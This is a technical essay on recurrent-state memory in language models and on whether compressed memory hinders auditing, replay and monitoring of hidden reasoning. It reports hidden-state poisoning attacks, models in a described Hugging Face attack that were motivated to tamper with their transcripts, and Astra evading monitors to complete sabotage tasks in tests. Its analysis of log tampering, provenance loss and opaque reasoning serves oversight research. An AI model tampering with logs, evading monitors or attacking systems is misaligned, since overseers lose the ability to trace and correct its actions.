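If the whole state of a purely recurrent model, including the convolution buffers, is replaced with the state from another text, the model continues exactly as if it had read that text. Replacing only part of the memory is more informative.

*Towards Universality* (2024) describes such a test on Mamba. In the text, token A is followed by B, and when A appears again the model should predict B. Just before the second A, the researchers replaced one layer's state with the state from a text in which a different token had followed A. Replacing layer 17's state lowered the score for B most. Replacing layer 20's state had a weaker effect, and replacing any other layer's state had hardly any.

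Afendulev and colleagues combined the KV cache from one text with the recurrent state from another in hybrid models. Each text had its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. In at least 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the value from the cache's text in the language specified in the state's text. Both halves of the memory came from real texts, so this is better evidence than their earlier experiment, in which they discarded one half.

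When the models kept only the cache, they could name the language they had been told to use but answered ordinary questions in English. A hybrid with an edited state might therefore describe its instructions correctly without following them.

Saved states can also be added together. Because the updates are linear, reading text A and then text B leaves the first layer in approximately the state

S_A G₁ ⋯ G_T + S_B

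where the factors G come from the tokens of B. The formula ignores the convolution, which mixes a few tokens at the boundary. A plain sum S_A + S_B also leaves out the decay and erasing that B would have caused, and in higher layers B's writes would have depended on A as well.

Mixed states can still be useful. *State Soup* (2024) describes a library of Mamba states, each saved after 32 examples of a task. States from the same task formed clusters, and mixing states improved performance with few examples. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Mamba-2 model could answer questions from the pooled states of documents it had read separately, often at least as well as when it read them together. Averaging KV caches in a similar way worked poorly in Llama 3 8B. *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) gives the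 states different weights.

### Training a starting state

*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) trained a starting state for each recurrent layer to replace the usual zero state, and left the slow weights unchanged. For Qwen3.5-4B, these states contained 12.6 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's size. The training data were about 48 programs the model had written that passed their tests.

On 84 other programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 48.8% to 72.2%. LoRA, which trains small additions to the slow weights, reached 61.5% in its best setting, but made the model worse when it trained only as many numbers as the starting state contains. On Falcon-H1-7B, which has Mamba-2 layers, the two methods were about equal, at 71.8% and 71.4%, up from 40.5%. The Qwen starting states also raised scores on two mathematics tests, by 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points, but didn't help with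 database queries.

The starting state fades like any other edit. Young compared the model's predictions with and without it and found that its direct influence had fallen to 0.03% by the last token of the prompt. Yet in 23 of the 27 problems that changed from wrong to right, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. Young concludes that a small remaining bias changes the model's first choice, and that the rest of the answer then develops differently.

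These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the prediction at the last prompt token determines how the answer begins. The top candidates may have been nearly tied, or the 0.03% may understate the difference. A new first character could also mean only a different format, so some of the gain may not come from better programming.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, avoid the fading by adding a trained vector h′ every time the layer reads its state. In Mamba, the two methods change the output yₜ as follows:

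Starting state: yₜ + Cₜ (Aₜ ⋯ A₁) h′

State offset: yₜ + Cₜ h′

They compared these methods on a Mamba with 130 million parameters:

| | Database queries correct | Average on language-understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 39.7% | 68.6 |
| Trained starting state | 51.8% | 77.4 |
| LoRA | 56.3% | 78.3 |
| State offset | 57.4% | 78.5 |

A trained prefix consists of made-up tokens placed before the text. In a state-space layer with fixed A and B, the prefix can affect later tokens only by changing the state from which the text begins, so a trained starting state can do at least as much. A starting state can therefore act as a prompt that doesn't appear in the text.

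The offset also did better in Young's comparison, gaining 27.1 points in a paired run where the starting state gained 23.5. But the layer adds the offset only to what it reads, so the offset never enters the stored state. For the same input, a saved state from that layer would look normal, although the states of the layers above would change.

### Scaling activations around the state

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steer a model by multiplying some of its activations. In Mamba-130M, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and selected 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activations varied strongly with the input. They set each to zero in turn and measured how much next-token accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2.

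The reported improvement averages 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. Mamba-130M's score rose from 84% to 92% on finding a planted sentence and from 66.7% to 76% on answering questions about a long text.

The ablations don't support a gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Steering the chosen target in layer 20 left the score unchanged at 72.5%, while steering a neighbouring layer lowered it to between 59% and 69%, and steering random subspaces in layer 20 lowered it to 67%. Elsewhere, Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% improvement on the same test. They also report 100% accuracy on a long-text benchmark for the unsteered 130-million-parameter model, with inputs cut to 256 tokens, which suggests that the scoring was too lenient.

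Mohan and colleagues take activations from the recurrent block in Mamba-130M, but they seem to scale the block's output rather than its stored state. The model's states have 1,536 channels, whereas its residual stream has 768. Scaling the output changes what the higher layers write to their states. Even if the scaling helps, it doesn't show that anyone can find and change a particular fact in memory.

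### Computing from an edit or being pushed toward an answer

An edit can produce the expected answer in two ways. The model may use the edited value in its next computation, or the edit may only make certain words more likely. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a test to distinguish these two cases in transformers.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a series of moves and write the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the residual vector at the token where the model had written it, but left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from the edited value, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the flipped state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91%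 in another, compared with about 2% for random edits.

Two controls showed that the edit did not supply the answer itself. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction usually changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another text, where the next state differed from the one the current move required. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases.

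They then examined ordinary steering vectors that made Qwen put verbs in the past tense and made a Llama model translate into Spanish. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference between activations with and without the task. At that size, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the right activations into every remaining layer. Scaled down to the natural size, they produced less than 2% of that effect.

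This doesn't prove that the vectors only push toward an output, because copying the natural activation into a single layer also had almost no effect. The model may spread the task over several layers. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Shih and colleagues changed which labels stood for which answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed tied to the old ones.

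### A test for recurrent state

No published study appears to have run this full test on a recurrent state. Wang and Reid come closest. In one experiment, they edited the state from "France" toward "Canada" and checked whether a question about the capital then produced "Ottawa". Across such questions, the edits produced the required answer in 19 of 192 trials on Mamba-3 and 12 on Mamba-1, compared with 2 to 4 for control edits. Some edits seem to have affected the later computation. But Wang and Reid edited the state at every token of the prompt, so the results don't show that the model stored the new value and used it later. In their two-hop tests, stronger edits often just made the model output the new concept.

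A better test would be to edit one layer's state once, before the model reads the next step. Suppose the model reads that a lift is on floor 2, and a researcher edits the state to represent floor 7. The model then reads that the lift goes up one floor. If it answers 8, it has probably computed from the edited value. An answer of 7 suggests that the edit only made the model more likely to output "7", and an answer of 3 means that it used the original floor. If the lift goes down two floors instead of up one, the answer should be 5.

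The edit should be about as large as the natural difference between the two states, and random edits of the same size should fail. In a hybrid, the KV cache still contains floor 2, so a failure could mean the model looked up the old value there. Small recurrent models would be easier to interpret. Chung and colleagues found that two-layer Gated DeltaNet and KDA models could track rearrangements of three objects for 200 steps after training on sequences of at most 60 steps. A researcher could change the arrangement stored in one layer and check whether the model applies all the later moves to the new one.

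## Whether compressed memory destroys the audit trail

Suppose a language model working as a purchasing assistant reads forty emails from suppliers and then pays an invoice into a fraudster's account. An investigator wants to know which email supplied the account number, when the model read it, and whether it affected the payment. An audit trail is a record from which the investigator can answer all three questions. The investigator may have three records: the text, the KV cache and the recurrent state.

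### Text, cache and state

The text is everything the model read and wrote, including the emails, the operator's instructions and any reasoning the model wrote out before paying. People can read and search it to see what came in and when, but they can see what affected the payment only if the written reasoning mentions it. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network, noted that reading such reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

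The text can also outlast the model's own memory. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, in which a model keeps its prompt and its last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens in between. A server can still save the discarded tokens, because the model wrote them as text.

The KV cache adds an entry for each token in each attention layer. The investigator can check how much weight the payment step gave to the entries from email 17, block those entries and run the step again. Even if the investigator deletes them, entries for later tokens may still contain the account number.

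The recurrent state merges all forty emails into the same matrices. It has no entry for email 17 to look up, block or delete.

### The case that the trail is lost

The investigator can't tell from the state alone where the account number came from. Suppose emails 12 and 17 both give it under the same key. A delta-rule layer stores it at email 12 and writes almost nothing at email 17, because the memory already returns the right value. The state is then nearly the same as if email 17 had never mentioned the number. An additive layer would store the number twice, but a single write at double strength would produce the same state.

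It also matters when the state is saved. If email 30 gives a new account number under the same key, a full-strength write erases the old one from that head. A state saved at the end of the day may therefore lack the content that led to that morning's payment. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, show that some inputs can make Mamba-based models lose earlier content, though they note that attention layers in a hybrid model may recover part of it.

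The operator also cannot cleanly delete the fraudulent email from the state, because subtracting a write correctly requires the keys and gates of every later token.

### Replaying the text

The reply to all this is that the state contains nothing mysterious. The model computed it from its slow weights W, its starting state S₀ and the tokens x₁ to x_T:

S_T = F(W, S₀, x₁, …, x_T)

Anyone who kept all of these can recompute the state and every state before it. The investigator can stop the computation just before the payment and examine the memory, including content that later emails overwrote.

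The investigator can also use replay to test what caused the payment. They can leave out email 17, replay everything else up to the payment, and see whether the model becomes less likely to choose the fraudster's account. If two emails gave the account number, the investigator has to leave out both. They also have to leave out any summary in which the model wrote down the number after reading email 17.

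During a replay, the model should read the output tokens from the log instead of generating them again. Otherwise, a tiny numerical difference could change one token, and everything after it would diverge from the original text.

This answers the objections about timing and provenance if the log is complete. It doesn't make the memory readable, because a replayed matrix is as hard to interpret as the original.

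### Numerical differences

A replay rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server may change the order of arithmetic operations depending on its hardware, its software version or the number of requests it is processing together. Recurrent models also tend to process a prompt in parallel chunks but their own output one token at a time. These two procedures give the same result only in exact arithmetic, where nothing is rounded.

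Within a layer, decay limits how much error can accumulate. With a steady gate of 0.99, errors from all past tokens can add up to at most 100 times the largest error from a single token. Without decay, they can keep accumulating. Some designs can also turn a tiny difference into a large one. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones process a token.

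An investigator therefore has to decide how much disagreement to accept. One way is to replay the same log on several hardware and batch settings and measure how much the resulting states differ. If the saved state differs from the replays by much more than they differ from each other, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

Any tolerance also hides real discrepancies. Suppose the investigator ignores differences smaller than a thousandth of a typical write. In a head with a steady gate of 0.99, the effect of a message missing from the log would fall below that threshold after about 690 tokens. With a gate of 0.999, it would take about 6,900 tokens, so heads that decay slowly are the best place to look for a missing message.

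### Missing and false logs

Replaying a conversation to recompute the model's state requires the chat transcript plus any hidden instructions, retrieved documents, images and tool results, the exact tokenization, and the weights of the model version that ran. If the provider deletes those weights, nobody can recompute the state from the text. If the server stored its states in 8 bits, the replay has to round them in the same way.

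Deleting the text but keeping the state may be worse for privacy than the reverse. A provider might delete a conversation's text after thirty days but keep the state so that the user can resume. The state still contains personal information, but nobody can replay the conversation, and the available decoders reconstruct only part of the text.

A matching replay doesn't prove the log is complete either, because different texts can lead to the same state, most obviously when the model has erased what distinguished them. In Kimi K3, a single token can shrink a channel to 0.67% of its previous content. Four such tokens in a row would leave about two parts in a billion, less than the rounding error of a newly written 32-bit entry. Two logs that differed only before those tokens could then produce the same contents in that channel.

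An operator can detect later changes to the log by saving a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single token. This works because tokens are exact. A replayed state may differ from the saved one by harmless rounding errors, which would also change the hash, so hashes are unsuitable for comparing the two.

The log also has to be stored where the model can't alter it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack were motivated to tamper with their transcripts.

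### Edited and merged states

If someone edits the state during a conversation, the text alone no longer determines it. The log has to record which layer changed, by how much and after which token, so that replay can make the same change at the same point. The log also has to include any trained starting state, since it replaces S₀.

Even without such a record, replay can reveal the edit. Subtracting the replayed state from the saved one shows what remains of the edit in the edited layer and how it affected the layers above. But a state offset would leave no trace in the layer where it is applied, because that layer never stores it.

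Merged states need a record for each source. Suppose an operator averages the states from documents A and B:

S = ½ S_A + ½ S_B

An investigator who has both texts and the two weights can rebuild S. An investigator who has only document B can calculate S_A = 2S − S_B, which gives A's state but not its text. An investigator who has neither text cannot determine which two states were averaged.

If the author of document A withdraws it, the operator can return to S_B. But if the model has read more text since the merge, what it wrote in the higher layers may depend on A, so the operator has to replay all of that text from S_B.

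### Memory that outlasts a conversation

These problems grow when a model carries its state from one session to the next. Suppose a user has 200 sessions of 5,000 tokens each, and every session starts from the final state of the one before. Checking the last state from scratch means replaying a million tokens. Saving the state at the start of each session reduces this to 5,000 tokens, but the investigator then has to trust the saved state.

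Model updates can break the chain, because replaying each session requires the weights it originally ran on.

A state shared among users is even harder to audit. The log must contain everyone's messages in the order the model read them, and an investigator may have no right to see most of those messages. If the third of 1,000 users asks the operator to delete their data, the operator has to replay the messages of the 997 who came later. Even then, some of the model's logged replies to those users may repeat the deleted information.

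*Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes an experimental design that separates fast weights from slow weights. Each input sequence has its own fast weights, which the program that calls the model carries from one segment to the next. All sequences share the slow weights. An operator could therefore discard one person's fast weights without affecting anyone else.

They also propose a "sleep" step that would transfer fast memories into the shared slow weights and then reset the fast ones, but they haven't tested it. After such a step, discarding a person's fast weights would no longer remove everything the model had learned from that person. An auditor would need a record of which memories went into each transfer.

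One experiment tested when a model should write to its memory. The model does several rounds of internal computation during each pass, and it can write either in every round or only between passes. After 240 training steps, recall was 52.0% when the model wrote in every round and 65.6% when it wrote only between passes. After 960 steps, both versions reached 100%. The version that wrote in every round also made about seven times as many writes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing or the number of writes slowed its learning. On this small task, writing only between passes worked at least as well and left fewer writes to account for.

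### What each record costs

Text takes by far the least space to store. The table gives the sizes for a 100,000-token conversation with Qwen3.8-27B, assuming 4 bytes for each token and each number in the recurrent state, and 2 bytes for every other number.

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| The text, as token numbers | 0.4 megabytes |
| The final recurrent state | 151 megabytes |
| The KV cache of the 16 attention layers | 6.6 gigabytes |
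| The recurrent state after every 1,000 tokens | 15.1 gigabytes |
| Every key, value and gate in the recurrent layers | 119 gigabytes |
| The recurrent state after every token | 15.1 terabytes |

A single saved state takes as much space as the token IDs for 37.7 million tokens. Replay also needs the model's weights, about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but one copy works for every conversation with that version of the model.

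Because a transformer only appends to its key-value cache, the final cache contains every earlier one. An investigator can see the cache as it was at token 30,000 by ignoring the later entries. To see each earlier state of a recurrent model, the investigator needs a saved copy or has to rerun the model on the text up to that point.

Saving every key, value and gate would give the recurrent layers a per-token record like the attention cache. The record would take 119 gigabytes, 18 times the size of the cache, if each head has its own keys, and less if heads share them. Because of that size, an operator would probably save it only for short stretches under investigation.

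It is more practical to log all the text and save a state occasionally. Saving one every 10,000 tokens takes 1.5 gigabytes, and an investigator never has to replay more than 10,000 tokens to reach a given point. In a hybrid model, the replay also needs the attention cache up to the saved state.

### What hybrids keep

A hybrid keeps part of the per-token record for as long as the server keeps the cache. Afendulev and colleagues found that two hybrids relied on the cache for exact facts, but on the recurrent state to follow an instruction about which language to answer in. The cache may therefore be enough to trace where an account number came from. But if an email told the assistant to treat the supplier as trusted, the cache might not show why the model accepted that number.

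The cache also doesn't record how information moved through the recurrent layers. An entry for token 5,000 may contain a number that a recurrent layer carried there from token 4,000. A large attention weight on token 5,000 would then show where the attention layer read the number, but not necessarily where the number came from.

Some attention layers could give a clearer record. Those in Kimi K3.1 Pro look up at most 2,048 positions per query, and a server could log which ones. The log could show that a layer had not read a particular email directly, although information from the email could still have reached that layer through the recurrent layers.

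### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Replay shows what a model took in and what its memory held, but investigators usually rely on written reasoning to learn what the model worked out from that information. A model that can do long chains of reasoning internally has less need to write them down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much room an architecture leaves for this. They break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, and mark the points people can read, such as the tokens of the prompt and reply. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations with no readable point in it. Operations that can run at the same time don't lengthen the chain, so adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a machine can add four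 pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

Many arrangements of operations can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that arrangement is generally too hard, so published figures are upper limits on its depth.

Let L be the number of layers, D the width of the model's vectors and T the number of tokens. In a transformer, each layer adds up about D numbers when it multiplies by a trained matrix and up to T numbers when it applies attention. Since the depth of a sum grows with the logarithm of its length, the total is

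O(L (log T + log D))

O notation omits constant factors. The chain ends when the model writes a token, so a longer text adds little. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of 11,662 at maximum text length, of which only 340 depends on text length.

With recurrent blocks, a chain can move up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down. It therefore has at most L steps up and T steps across, which gives

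O((L + T) log D)

The length of the text now matters a great deal. For 64 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the first formula gives 1,856 and the second about 1.57 million, with constant factors left out.

The third case is a persistent black-box memory, which people can't read and the model keeps between queries. If the model can read an item, process it further and write the result back, the depth has no limit in terms of L, T and D. The number of times the model runs could limit it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that limit to be too high to be reassuring.

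### Why a linear recurrence is less worrying

The formula for recurrent blocks covers recurrences in general, but it is far too pessimistic for Mamba and the delta-rule layers. Their updates are linear in the state, which allows a shortcut.

Suppose one token changes a state s to 0.5s + 1, and the next multiplies the result by 0.8 and adds 2. Together they change s to 0.4s + 2.8, which has the same form as each single update. A machine can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 steps.

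In Mamba, combining two updates takes one multiplication and one addition for each number, so the 17 rounds have a depth of about 34 per layer. In a delta-rule layer with 128 key channels, each round multiplies two 128-by-128 matrices, which has a depth of about 8, so the 17 rounds have a depth of about 136 per layer.

Sheffield and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own version of the measure. Mamba has only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer, even if it runs one token at a time in practice. DeltaNet layers add somewhat more than Mamba, but not a massive amount. For a transformer, they estimate the depth as roughly

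L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

For the 64-layer example, this gives 5,248. Replacing 48 of the attention layers with delta-rule layers would roughly double that number, which would still be far below 1.57 million.

A nonlinear recurrence generally has no such shortcut, because the single function that combines its updates usually gets more complicated with every token. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that some nonlinear recurrent networks can't run in a small number of parallel rounds, under the standard assumption that some problems are inherently sequential. The proof lets the numbers in the state become more precise as the text gets longer, so that a single number can store an entire stack of symbols. Real states have only 16 or 32 bits per number, so the theorem describes what nonlinear designs can do in principle rather than what current models do.

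A linear recurrence can still do some hidden step-by-step work. The small Gated DeltaNet models of Chung and colleagues tracked 200 successive rearrangements of three objects without writing out intermediate steps. But repeatedly combining the rearrangements in pairs gives the same result in only eight rounds, so this is a restricted kind of serial computation.

A linear recurrence is therefore much less of a concern for hidden reasoning than a nonlinear one. Linearity helps less with provenance, because a linear memory can hold a password, merge it with other content and lose the record of where it came from without adding any depth. Linearity does make replay faster, because the model can process a logged text in parallel.

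### Weight updates and long-term memory

Sheffield and colleagues call their version NLS depth. Their main change is a rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned from human-readable material to produce its output at a given point, the output must not include added symbols or vectors without a human-readable meaning, and training must not have turned the tokens into a code for something else. Output still counts as readable after ordinary later training, even if that training garbles the written reasoning. Developers can therefore calculate NLS depth before they train a model, but a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee legible reasoning.

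They also allow each operation to do more, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable. They calculated a limit of 1,954 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490.

Test-time training fares much worse than Mamba in their appendix. A gradient step can carry information from the top of the model back to earlier layers, which an ordinary forward pass can't do. The next batch of text then passes through the changed weights, continuing the chain of computation. TTT-E2E, for example, updates layers in the last quarter of the model about every 1,000 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, a chain could go back down and up through that quarter about 100 times, making it roughly 50 times as long as a forward pass is deep.

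They worry more about TTT-E2E than about simpler schemes because its outer loop optimises what the updates store for later use. But they consider most test-time training much less concerning than a model that feeds its final vector back into its first layer at every step. They also accept that it might seem less concerning under other reasonable definitions.

Training that a provider does between uses doesn't count toward NLS depth. A provider could train its model on each day's conversations overnight without increasing that depth, although this would make it harder to tell where the model had learned something.

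For long-term memory, NLS depth depends on the longest chain of unreadable memories where the model wrote each memory after reading the previous one. Sheffield and colleagues consider such slow loops somewhat less worrying than fast ones. They discuss, but don't adopt, a definition that would ignore loops that advance only about once a day or week.

The number of parallel rounds depends heavily on how the memory re-enters the model. Resuming from yesterday's Mamba state works like continuing a longer text, because each layer receives only its own old state. In the example with 200 sessions, going from 5,000 tokens to a million raises the number of rounds from 13 to 20. If the model instead saved vectors from its top layer and read them at the bottom the next day, each session could add a forward pass or more.

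Depth also does not capture the effect of many models sharing a memory. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a companion measure, the total computation in any group of models that exchange unreadable information. A thousand agents that share a state might have little more depth than one agent, but would do about a thousand times as much computation with no readable step between them.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

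The measure became a public issue in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times on the same token before producing any output. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. This recurrence runs through the model's depth rather than along the text, so it adds no compressed memory of earlier tokens.

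Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

That leaves a lot uncertain, because GPT-4's architecture isn't public. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. It's also unclear whether the quoted statement refers to depth for one token or for a whole reply. The difference matters for looped models whose passes share a KV cache, because an early pass can then read the results of a late pass on a previous token, so depth grows with every token. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way.

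OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible reason that Astra is harder to monitor, but say the cause is unclear.

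Outsiders can't check any of this without access. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the NLS measure, proposes that companies show independent experts their unredacted evidence on how architecture affects monitoring. The experts would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

### Whether a state could count as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over as many as 48 steps. Each step passes the draft and a set of vectors to the next. The limit on the model's depth is 608,016 if the vectors count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the limit for the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

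To justify the lower figure, Engels and colleagues replaced each vector with one built mainly from its few most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on their benchmarks, so it didn't seem to need anything else in the vectors. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model as deep, because nobody trained those vectors to correspond to human-readable material. They also expect this kind of interpretation to work less well as models get larger.

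A similar test for a recurrent state would periodically replace it with a version rebuilt only from what people can read in it, then check whether the model still performs as well. No published method comes close to passing. When Wang and Reid removed the strongest lens directions from Mamba-2's state, the model kept all 37 of its correct answers, so it must have relied on something outside the part they removed.

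A developer who wants readable long-term memory can have the model write a summary at the end of each session, then start the next session with that text and an empty state. Sheffield and colleagues don't count such summaries as adding depth. A summary may leave out details that the state would have kept, but people can read it, correct it and delete sentences.
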